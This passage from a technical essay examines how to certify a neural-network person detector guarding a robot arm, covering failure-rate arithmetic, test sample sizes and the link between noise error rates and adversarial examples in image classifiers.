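| Independent, one detection stops the arm | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Independent, two detections needed | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One person in 1,000 missed in 90 per cent of frames | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Fully correlated | 10⁻² | 0.1 |
| PL d limit, for comparison | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The crouching people raise the per-frame miss rate only from 1.00 to 1.09 per cent, a difference too small for most tests of a detector to measure, but they increase the dangerous-failure rate by a factor of six million. The rate would stay within PL d only if a crouching person approached the arm no more than about once in 67 years.

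Even if misses of the crouching person were independent from frame to frame, the network would need 88 frames to bring the dangerous-failure rate for these people within the limit. At ten images a second, that takes almost nine seconds, in which time a worker covers 14 metres. A faster camera could take 88 frames in half a second, but consecutive images would be nearly identical, so if the network missed the person in one, it would probably miss them in most of the others.

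Counting whole approaches exposes the problem much sooner. If a test team recorded 5,000 approaches and checked whether the network detected each person in time, it would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one crouching person whom the network missed throughout the approach. At ten approaches an hour, the recording would take three weeks.

Driving data also suggest that misses have causes that last longer than a frame. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) followed 142 pedestrians through sequences of images taken from a car. In 17 sequences, the detector missed the pedestrian or located them poorly less than two seconds before a possible collision. In one plotted sequence, the detector first found a distant pedestrian 2.5 seconds before the possible collision and lost them a quarter of a second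 later. Lyssenko and colleagues connect such losses with people disappearing behind objects. They deliberately did not use a top-performing detector, so 17 in 142 does not show how often good detectors fail. But distance and obstructions also affect good detectors, and neither changes much from one frame to the next.

Persistence also matters for adversarial examples. If someone alters the pixels of one image so that the network misses the worker, detecting the worker in the next unaltered image can still stop the arm. An adversarial patch printed on a shirt stays in view for the whole approach, so it could cause five misses in a row if it works from each angle and distance in the approach.

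### What detectors miss in tests

Published miss rates for pedestrians vary widely with which pedestrians are counted and how the detector is set. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) lists ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022 and tested on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes photographed from cars. The detectors' miss rates ranged from 8.7 to 11.0 per cent for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible, and from 33 to 53 per cent for people less than 65 per cent visible.

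These figures are log-average miss rates. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score and counts only those that reach a threshold set by its operator. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. The log-average combines the miss rates at nine thresholds, which range from allowing one false alarm per 100 images to allowing one per image. It is useful for ranking detectors, but a machine runs at one threshold, where its miss rate can differ from the log-average.

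Feifel and colleagues therefore trained 44 detectors of their own and separately assessed them on the pedestrians most important to detect from a moving car. These were people who were clearly visible and within about 22 metres, the stopping distance from 30 kilometres per hour under their assumptions. The test images contained 348 of them. At the safest threshold for each detector, 37 of the 44 detectors missed nobody in this group, and the other seven each missed one person, or 0.29 per cent of the group.

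This is much better than 9 per cent, but still some way from what the robot cell needs. A detector that finds all 348 people could, at 95 per cent confidence, still have a miss rate of up to 0.86 per cent. Feifel and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same 348 pedestrians on whom they report the result, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new people. The safest thresholds produced many false alarms. Even the best detector by this measure produced about one detection unrelated to any pedestrian for every two images, so at ten images a second the robot arm would hardly ever move.

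Kurzidem and colleagues tested people detection indoors, where a robot cell would use it. People appeared 7,532 times in their 2,520 test frames, and the network missed 1,897 of these appearances, or 25 per cent. They had deliberately collected difficult examples, including people behind objects and people whose clothing covered them completely. The 25 per cent is therefore a miss rate for hard cases, not an estimate of the per-frame miss rate over the operating distribution, in which most workers stand upright in plain view.

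They then asked how many consecutive frames would reduce the misses to fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the limit for PL b. Since 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, they arrived at nine frames. But this compares a probability for nine frames with a limit per hour without accounting for the number of approaches, so it is correct only for one approach an hour. With ten approaches an hour, nine frames would give 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL a, and the system would need 11 frames to reach PL b.

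Kurzidem and colleagues say that nine frames are enough only if the samples are statistically independent, which they equate with no systematic errors. Their pictures suggest that the samples are not independent. One shows a person bending down to tie a shoe, and another shows a person carrying a box that hides most of the body from the camera. Tying a shoe takes several seconds, so the network could easily miss the same person in nine frames, or in 50.

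### How many approaches a test needs

Suppose the manufacturer avoids the problem of correlated frames by counting each time a person walks up to the arm as one approach. A second system, perhaps a light curtain, records every entry so that the team knows when the network has missed someone. How many approaches must pass without a miss before the manufacturer can claim a miss probability below 10⁻⁷?

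If the true probability of a miss is p per approach, the chance of no misses in N independent approaches is (1 − p)ᴺ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 10⁻⁷, N must be large enough that a detector with p = 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. That requires about 3/p, or 3 × 10⁷, approaches, which would take about 340 years at ten an hour. If the network missed one person during the test, the team would need about 4.7 × 10⁷ approaches in total to support the same claim, or roughly 540 years.

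A fleet of a thousand identical cells would shorten the wait for 3 × 10⁷ approaches to about four months. The light curtain would have to protect people during that time, because the evidence needed to justify relying on the detector would not yet exist. Retraining the network would restart the count. Conditions in the cells would also have to be representative of those where later customers will use the detector.

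Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argued that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates much below 10⁻⁷ per hour because it would take far too long. They also showed that models which extrapolate from past improvements do not remove the need for this testing. They were writing about aircraft, where the limit can be 10⁻⁹ per hour. PL d is less demanding, so a large fleet could just about supply the evidence, but PL e is already in the range they considered impractical to demonstrate by testing.

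Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers start with no opinion about a program's reliability, and it runs for some period without failing, it has only an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. After one faultless year, then, the robot cell has an even chance of another, but PL d requires an average of more than a million hours between dangerous failures. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence, such as good development practice, could make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

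The same arithmetic applies to carmakers. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They use the term "Approval Trap" for building a system first and then trying to prove its safety by driving it, which would require a large fleet and many years.

Their example counts encounters with pedestrians, not frames, and a sensor fails if it detects the pedestrian too late for the car to stop. A sensor that misses nobody in 1,000 encounters gets an estimated miss probability of 1 in 1,002. By the same formula, the robot cell would need about ten million failure-free approaches for an estimate of 10⁻⁷. This is a third of the earlier number because the formula gives an average over the possible miss rates, while the earlier calculation gives an upper limit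 that the true rate exceeds only in unlucky cases. Werling and colleagues reduce the testing a hundredfold by combining three sensors, provided that the sensors fail independently.

### Whether the sample represents the cell

All these calculations assume that the test team draws its approaches at random from the operating distribution. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that developers of image networks almost never do this. Developers usually choose categories, such as people in daylight and people at night, and then fill each one with whatever pictures they can find or take, and pictures that are easy to find may also be easy to classify.

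Collecting more images does not fix this problem. The error of an estimate from a random sample shrinks as the sample grows, but a non-random sample adds a further error that depends on how strongly an image's chance of selection is correlated with the network's accuracy on it. Nobody can measure this correlation from the sample itself. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that, with a correlation of only 0.1, testing half of all possible images would give an estimate no more accurate than testing 100 images chosen at random. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of ten.

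Their upper limit on the error assumes the worst possible selection of test data, so it does not prove that any particular test set is misleading. A small bias in the test images may not matter much for an ordinary image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, but the robot cell has a much stricter limit. If the detector misses one approach in a million and the test set leaves out those approaches, the test overlooks a miss probability ten times the permitted value.

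Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some settings do provide random samples. For example, a hospital could test a network on every X-ray it took in a year, if it assumes that next year's will be similar. The manufacturer could likewise record every approach to the robot cell for a year, 87,600 in all. If the network missed nobody, the manufacturer could claim at 95 per cent confidence that the network fails fewer than 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, a limit still too high even for PL a. The claim would hold only for that hall. It would also be too optimistic if the same 40 workers had made nearly all the approaches, because a new colleague who dressed or moved unusually would not resemble any of them.

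### Error estimates for a driverless train

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) carry out the full conversion for driverless freight trains, which must stop for obstacles on the track. They assume that twice a day either an obstacle appears or fog or a similar problem degrades the images. A detection module has two channels, one neural and one using conventional image processing, and each misses 4 per cent of obstacles. The module fails when both miss, which has a probability of 0.0016. The result is 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour.

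Their target for the train is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. One module's rate is more than 1,000 times too high, and they meet the target only by combining three modules and assuming that their errors are independent. They treat each obstacle as one decision and take no credit for repeated images, which avoids the problem of correlated frames. The robot cell faces 120 times as many demands per hour as the train, so the same module would miss someone there about every 62 hours.

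To check the 4 per cent figure, Peleska and colleagues first consider showing the network many random images and counting its mistakes. They calculate that 367,702 images would determine the error to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. Other researchers had estimated that demonstrating an error probability of 10⁻¹² would take 10¹³ images. Peleska and colleagues consider this estimate irrelevant because they believe no training method available in 2023 could guarantee errors below 1 per cent.

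They worry more about whether the images are independent. A tester might treat images of a cow, a car and a fallen tree as three separate trials, but the network may classify all three using the same few features, so that the second and third add little information. It might also process two pictures of cows quite differently. They conclude that testers cannot justify their choice of samples without looking inside the network.

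Their alternative divides the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output. Testers then estimate how often a random image falls into each class. The probability of a dangerous error is the sum of these frequencies over all classes of missed obstacles, plus an allowance for undiscovered classes, which Peleska and colleagues cautiously count as missed obstacles too.

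*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) explains how to look for undiscovered classes. The method resembles collecting picture cards until the set is complete. Testers draw random images until they have seen every known class, and repeat this many times to learn how many draws it usually takes. They then suppose that there is one more class, with a small probability of appearing in each draw, and calculate how many further draws would very likely produce an image from it. If no such image appears in those draws, they can conclude with the chosen confidence that the only classes still missing, if any, are rarer than the one they supposed.

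This improves on only counting errors, because it can reveal which parts of the network a test has never exercised. But by the earlier arithmetic, the testers still need about 3 × 10⁷ random images to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one from a class with a probability of 10⁻⁷. They also draw the images from a database of obstacles, so Goldman and Tsotsos's objection applies to whoever assembled the database.

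Gleirscher and colleagues advise developers to check the network for adversarial examples before they begin these tests. For example, the network might detect only one of two similar vehicles at a level crossing. They advise this because developers have to retrain the network and repeat all the runs if it misses too many obstacles in the statistical test.

### A target for the network itself

The team training the network for the robot cell needs a target it can test against during development, and a per-frame miss rate would be the most convenient. The team has to work backwards to it from the permitted 10⁻⁷ misses per approach. If misses in the five frames are independent, the permitted rate is about 4 per cent of frames, because 0.04⁵ is about 10⁻⁷. If the network always detects a person in all five frames or in none, the permitted rate is only 0.00001 per cent. The team cannot tell from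 the safety requirement which figure applies, because that depends on how the finished network fails.

Kurzidem and colleagues ran into this difficulty in practice. Their risk assessment quickly produced a requirement for the whole system that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. Dividing this into requirements for the machine learning model was, in their words, "currently non-trivial", and they consider it impossible to derive definite requirements for the model's performance. They recommend starting with an incomplete specification, then repeatedly testing the network, studying what it misses and revising the requirements. If no remedy works, the developers have to renegotiate the requirement.

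In their own project, they added cameras at different angles to see around boxes, and a conventional motion detector to find people in unusual poses. The motion detector would probably catch a worker who is bending down, but not one who then keeps still. They also want developers to specify properties that a count of misses does not capture, including robustness to noise. In one example, adding noise below a stated size to clear images is allowed to cause at most 0.01 per cent new errors. If those errors were missed people and each lasted for the person's whole approach, the rate would still be 1,000 times what the robot cell can allow.

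## The argument that adversarial examples follow from ordinary errors in noise

Every camera image contains some random noise, and developers can add more to test how often a network makes errors. In 2019, Ford and colleagues at Google Brain argued that the result of such a test also predicts how close the nearest adversarial example is. If a network gets one in a hundred noisy copies of an image wrong, it should also get wrong some image very close to the original, and that image is an adversarial example.

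If the argument is right, an adversarial example doesn't indicate anything strange in the network. The argument also provides a formula that links the distance to the nearest error with an error rate, which an engineer who has just seen an adversarial example would want. But the formula gives the error rate in random noise, and noise is only one reason a camera might miss a worker.

### The distance to a flat boundary

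The argument starts with one image of a worker that the network classifies correctly. Its pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Adding a separate random number to each value makes a noisy copy of the image. The random numbers come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Repeating this produces many noisy copies, and μ is the share that the network misclassifies.

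The half-space model assumes that, near the image, the error set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let d be the shortest distance from the image to this boundary. Noise causes an error only if it moves the image by more than d in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Movement in the other 3,071 directions runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so its component in the perpendicular direction is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The probability that this component exceeds d is

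μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half, so d is positive.

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels out of 256, and the network gets 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original image. A typical noisy copy is about 5.5 from the original (σ times the square root of the number of values), which is 24 times as far. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by about one brightness level.

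The difference arises because noise is spread across 3,072 directions and typically moves an image only about 0.1 toward or away from the boundary. Someone who crafts a change can direct all of it toward the boundary. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In a colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, it would be 208 away, while the nearest error would still be at 0.23 if the error rate were the same.

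This square-root relation is older than the 2019 paper. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves a version of it for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, and credits earlier work by Fawzi and others with extending it to more general classifiers. Structural engineers use a similar calculation to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. In the First Order Reliability Method, which *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes as a standard tool, they convert all the uncertain loads and strengths to Gaussian variables and search for the closest combination that causes failure, which corresponds to an adversarial example. They then assume that the boundary there is flat and calculate the probability of failure from the distance.

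### Error rates as low as a safety target

The robot cell may miss at most one approach in ten million, which is far below 1 per cent. The table therefore applies the same formula to much lower error rates, with σ still at 0.1 and 3,072 values per image.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Average change per value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.31 | 1.4 |
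| 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.79 | 3.7 |

Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. The tail of a bell curve thins so quickly that a small step outward removes most of the remaining errors. The network would need an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ to push the nearest error out to 5.5, the distance of the typical noisy copy.

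Under the half-space model, a very low error rate does not eliminate adversarial examples. An engineer who managed to show that a network errs on only one noisy copy in ten million should still expect an attacker to succeed with a change of two or three brightness levels per value. Ford and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even in very strong noise, with σ at 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away, and they show that changes smaller than this are almost invisible in such photographs.

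The same arithmetic means that a network can have a nearby error and still have a very low error rate in noise. Suppose the nearest error is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5. The network gets 0.6 per cent of noisy copies wrong if σ is 0.2, about three in ten million if σ is 0.1, and fewer than one in 10²³ if σ is 0.05. An engineer can't convert the distance into an error rate without knowing the noise level.

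Repeated frames make the target even easier to meet. Noise changes completely from one frame to the next, so if it were the only cause of misses, misses in the five frames would be independent, and the network could miss the worker in just under 4 per cent of frames and still meet the target. At σ = 0.1, that error rate corresponds to a nearest error at a distance of 0.18. The robot cell would meet PL d even though every image of the worker had an adversarial example closer than in the 1 per cent case.

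### What holds for any error set

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem Christer Borell published in 1975, which does not assume that the network's boundary is flat. It is named after the old problem of finding the shape that encloses the most land with a fence of a given length, which is a circle.

The Gaussian version concerns a set E that random noise hits with probability μ. Thicken this set by adding every point within a distance ε of it. The noise will hit the thicker set more often, and the increase depends on the shape of E. Borell proved that a half-space gains the least. For a noisy copy x and any error set E, it follows that

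P[distance from x to E ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Now choose ε to be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. The left side is then one half, so the expression inside Φ on the right can be at most zero, and

median distance ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right side is the half-space formula again. If a network gets 1 per cent of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network or the shape of its error set. At an error rate of 10⁻⁷, at least half lie within 0.52. For a given error rate, a flat boundary is the best case, since any other shape puts the errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

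The theorem applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image at their centre. For example, suppose the network classified everything within a distance of 5.7 from the clean image correctly and everything farther away wrongly. About 1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would fall beyond that distance, so the error rate would be the same as before. The typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image would be 5.7 from one. No theorem rules out such a network. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks have errors at the distance from clean images that the half-space model predicts.

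### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error while staying within a set distance of the original. If the boundary were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times the noise level.

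Most of the results were close to this line. The networks tested had ordinary training, training on noisy images or, for one CIFAR-10 network, adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than the model predicts.

The agreement is looser than it sounds. Each plotted point is a median over 50 images, and the attack does not always find the nearest error, so the true distances may be smaller. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The half-space model predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024, which the network classified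 as an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38 per cent of the noisy copies would be errors. Either the network very often classified the noisy panda as an indri, or the boundary there was not flat.

To test the isoperimetric inequality, they generated 1,000 noisy copies of each image and attacked every copy. In all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was already close to the largest value the inequality allows. Developers can therefore make noisy images much safer from attack only by reducing the error rate in noise. The adversarially trained network had improved mostly in this way, and it tolerated more noise than the ordinary network before its error rate reached 1 per cent.

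Training on noise also moved the nearest errors farther away, though less than adversarial training did. Several published defences had seemed to stop attacks until other researchers showed that they only made errors harder to find. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion much earlier.

No network in these experiments came near a safety target. One CIFAR-10 network, trained at σ = 0.15, classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of new ones. Another was trained and tested at σ = 0.1, and about 40 per cent of the test images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000. The formula and the theorem do not depend on these figures, which are now mainly of historical interest because the network designs date from 2016 or earlier and newer ones have long since replaced them.

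### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The inequality for noise describes what happens around a single image. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) did something similar for a whole data distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, which shares an author with the later 2019 paper. They invented a distribution simple enough to analyse and trained networks to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3.

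One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from ordinary points, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were valid inputs, with no noise or distortion, but they were so rare that random sampling had missed them.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this must happen to any classifier with a small error rate on the inner sphere. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, which is 0.23 when n = 500 and μ = 10⁻⁷. So in this invented world, a classifier with a very low failure rate still has errors nearby. That rate is the true operating rate because the points come from the operating distribution.

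A simpler network, designed for the task, did even better. With unlimited training data, it learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it still had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. At ten decisions an hour, that rate would mean one error every 10¹⁹ hours on average.

Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error set, a half-space containing 1 per cent of the digits, whose average distance from a digit was 6.59. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits therefore does not force errors to be this close at that error rate, and their closeness is due to something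 about the network.

### Handwritten digits, fog and low contrast

MNIST also provides an exception to the link between adversarial training and robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained digit classifier that withstood small changes well. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it was right 78.2 per cent of the time, against 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. With a random fifth of the pixels corrupted, its accuracy fell to 27.5 per cent, against 81.4 per cent for the ordinary network.

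The likely reason is that the digits are almost entirely black and white. A network can learn to round every pixel to one or the other, which erases any change too small to cross the threshold, but not larger noise. The boundary around each digit is then far from flat, so the half-space formula fails. A developer could therefore make a network robust to small crafted changes while making it worse in random noise.

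Photographs do not allow this trick, and in photographs robustness to Gaussian noise did not carry over to every other kind of disturbance. Ford and colleagues tested 15 corruptions, including blur, snow and brightness changes, at five levels of severity. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.3 per cent with ordinary training to 80.9 per cent, but it sharply reduced accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images at the most severe level.

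| Training | Low contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 18.0% | 24.0% |

These losses are large enough that if steam or a failing lamp reduced the contrast in the robot cell, the network that performs better in noise and under attack could miss far more people than the ordinary one.

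Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, traced the pattern to the scale of the disturbance. Noise changes fine detail, while fog and low contrast change large areas smoothly. Training on noise or adversarial examples makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. When they added only very smooth noise, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

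Yin and colleagues found that this explanation is incomplete when they tried to use it. They trained a network on artificial noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as fog. In simulated fog at the highest severity, its accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary network. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also concludes that it is less obvious how to make a network robust to fog, haze and low contrast than to noise.

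Image compression can reduce a network's accuracy even when nobody has designed it to fool the network. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57 per cent of very noisy photographs correctly, but only 10 per cent when they used versions saved as compressed JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference. A factory that switched its cameras to a different compression setting would be making a similar change, and tests with Gaussian noise would not have covered it.

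### Later tests of the geometry

The sphere result encouraged a broader explanation of adversarial examples, that high-dimensional geometry makes them unavoidable. This explanation relies on concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional spaces, most of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. If images behaved this way, even a small set of errors would be near almost every image.

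Measurements on real images mostly count against the broader claim. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that concentration alone could not explain why existing networks are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that, with changes of up to eight brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10, concentration would still allow the best possible classifier to limit successful attacks to 6.3 per cent of images. The best networks on RobustBench fail on nearly 30 per cent of images under attack. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) summarises these studies as showing that concentration explains only a small part of the problem.

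These results are consistent with the isoperimetric inequality, because they concern the distribution of photographs and the inequality concerns noise around one photograph. But they mean that one cannot simply replace the noise in the theorem with images of the workers who approach the robot arm.

The most thorough recent test is by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and computer-generated scenes, each at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They first showed that the images of any one class fill a vanishingly small part of the space of possible images, and that this part shrinks as resolution rises. This violates the assumptions behind the theorems on the inevitability of adversarial examples. One such theorem gives a minimum probability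 that an image has a nearby error, but for these images the minimum was negative and so placed no constraint on the actual probability.

Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. For one seed classifier, the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool the network on 90 per cent of images fell tenfold between the lowest and highest resolutions. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total length of the change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29, and the errors were no closer in total distance. The attacker could spread a longer change over many more pixels, where it was harder to see. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, one that probably does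 not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

The narrower claim that boundaries are roughly flat close to an image has held up better. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) replaced each network near an image with a linear approximation and calculated the approximation's error rate in noise using a multi-class version of the half-space formula. They compared this with the network's measured error rate on 10,000 noisy copies of the image. The two rates agreed well in weak noise and less well in strong noise. For more robust networks, whose boundaries tend to be flatter, they continued to agree in stronger noise.

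However, a check with 10,000 copies gives little information about rates near 10⁻⁷. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within 10 per cent takes about 10⁹ random samples for each image, by a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). At such low rates, a few small pockets of errors away from the flat boundary could contribute more than the boundary itself, and the formula would leave them out. To reduce the number of samples, Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to find the regions where errors occur and then concentrate the random sampling there.

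It also remains disputed whether adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes are the same phenomenon. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied both in an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary errors occurred mainly on images close to the true dividing line between two classes, which people also find difficult, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This difference suggests two phenomena, but about 90 per cent of the adversarial errors disappeared when the attack could use only images that the task itself might have produced. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and in both cases the remaining errors resembled ordinary ones. These results support the practical link with noise that Ford and colleagues proposed, but give less support to the idea that adversarial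 examples need no further explanation.

### From noise to the robot cell

Ford and colleagues studied image classifiers in artificial noise and made no claim about PL, SIL or failures per hour. Applying their formula to a safety function is an inference that needs further assumptions.

The closest link to machinery comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) write that a machine's risk assessment needs a probability of failure, and that tests with random corruptions can help estimate it. They leave out adversarial robustness because they regard it as mainly a security concern for machinery. They also note that training for either kind of robustness usually brings only limited or selective improvement in the other, a more cautious reading of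 the evidence than the one from 2019.

The noise in the experiments is also much stronger than a decent camera produces in good light. Suppose the camera above the robot cell has noise of about 2.5 brightness levels, or σ = 0.01. If the nearest error to an image of a worker is 0.23 away, the half-space model gives a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁹ that camera noise causes a miss, which is effectively zero. The same network may still miss a worker who kneels down, because kneeling changes the image by far more than 0.23 and in a way unrelated to Gaussian noise.

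Even where noise does matter, such as in a dark hall, the manufacturer needs the miss rate averaged over all the images the camera will record, and a typical distance to the nearest error is not enough to calculate it. Suppose σ is 0.1 and 999 images in 1,000 have their nearest error at 1.0, where noise practically never causes a miss. The remaining image, perhaps of someone in dark clothes against a dark floor, has an error at 0.1, and noise causes a miss in 16 per cent of its noisy copies. The average miss rate per frame is then 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and practically all of it comes from the one image in 1,000. An adversarial example found near one of the other 999 would not reveal this rate.

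## Why random testing does not reveal adversarial weakness

Sutton and colleagues show that an accurate classifier can withstand random noise and still fail on almost every image after a tiny crafted change, much smaller than the noise. They call this the paradox of apparent stability. Suppose the manufacturer of the robot cell tests an image of a worker with 2,000 different samples of random noise, and the network detects the worker every time. These tests do not rule out a very similar image on which the network misses the worker.

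Sutton and colleagues start from the same flat boundary as Ford and colleagues, but their advice sounds like the opposite. Ford and colleagues want researchers to test their defences in noise, while Sutton and colleagues consider random noise an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples. Most of this disagreement comes from how strong the noise is.

### The chance of crossing a nearby boundary

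Imagine an image at the centre of a ball of radius δ, with a flat boundary passing at a smaller distance ε from the centre. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and every point in the cap is an error. If a random change is equally likely to land anywhere in the ball, the probability of an error is the cap's share of the ball's volume. For an image with n values, Sutton and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits this probability to

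P(error) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

Suppose the ball's radius is twice the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, the cap beyond the boundary makes up 16 per cent of the ball, so two dozen random changes would almost certainly find an error. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the probability that a random change finds an error is at most 10⁻¹⁹², because such a change typically moves the image only about a fiftieth to a thirtieth of the way to the boundary.

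Gaussian noise behaves similarly. If its typical length is k times the distance to the nearest error, the half-space model gives an error rate of

μ = Φ(−√n/k)

The table applies this formula to two image sizes.

| Noise length ÷ distance to nearest error (k) | Error rate, 3,072 values | Error rate, 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ | below 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³²⁹ |
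| 24 | 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 100 | 29% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 167 | 37% | 1% |

With the smaller images, a tester using random noise 10 times as large as the smallest adversarial change would need about 67 million noisy copies to expect a single error.

### Earlier measurements of the gap

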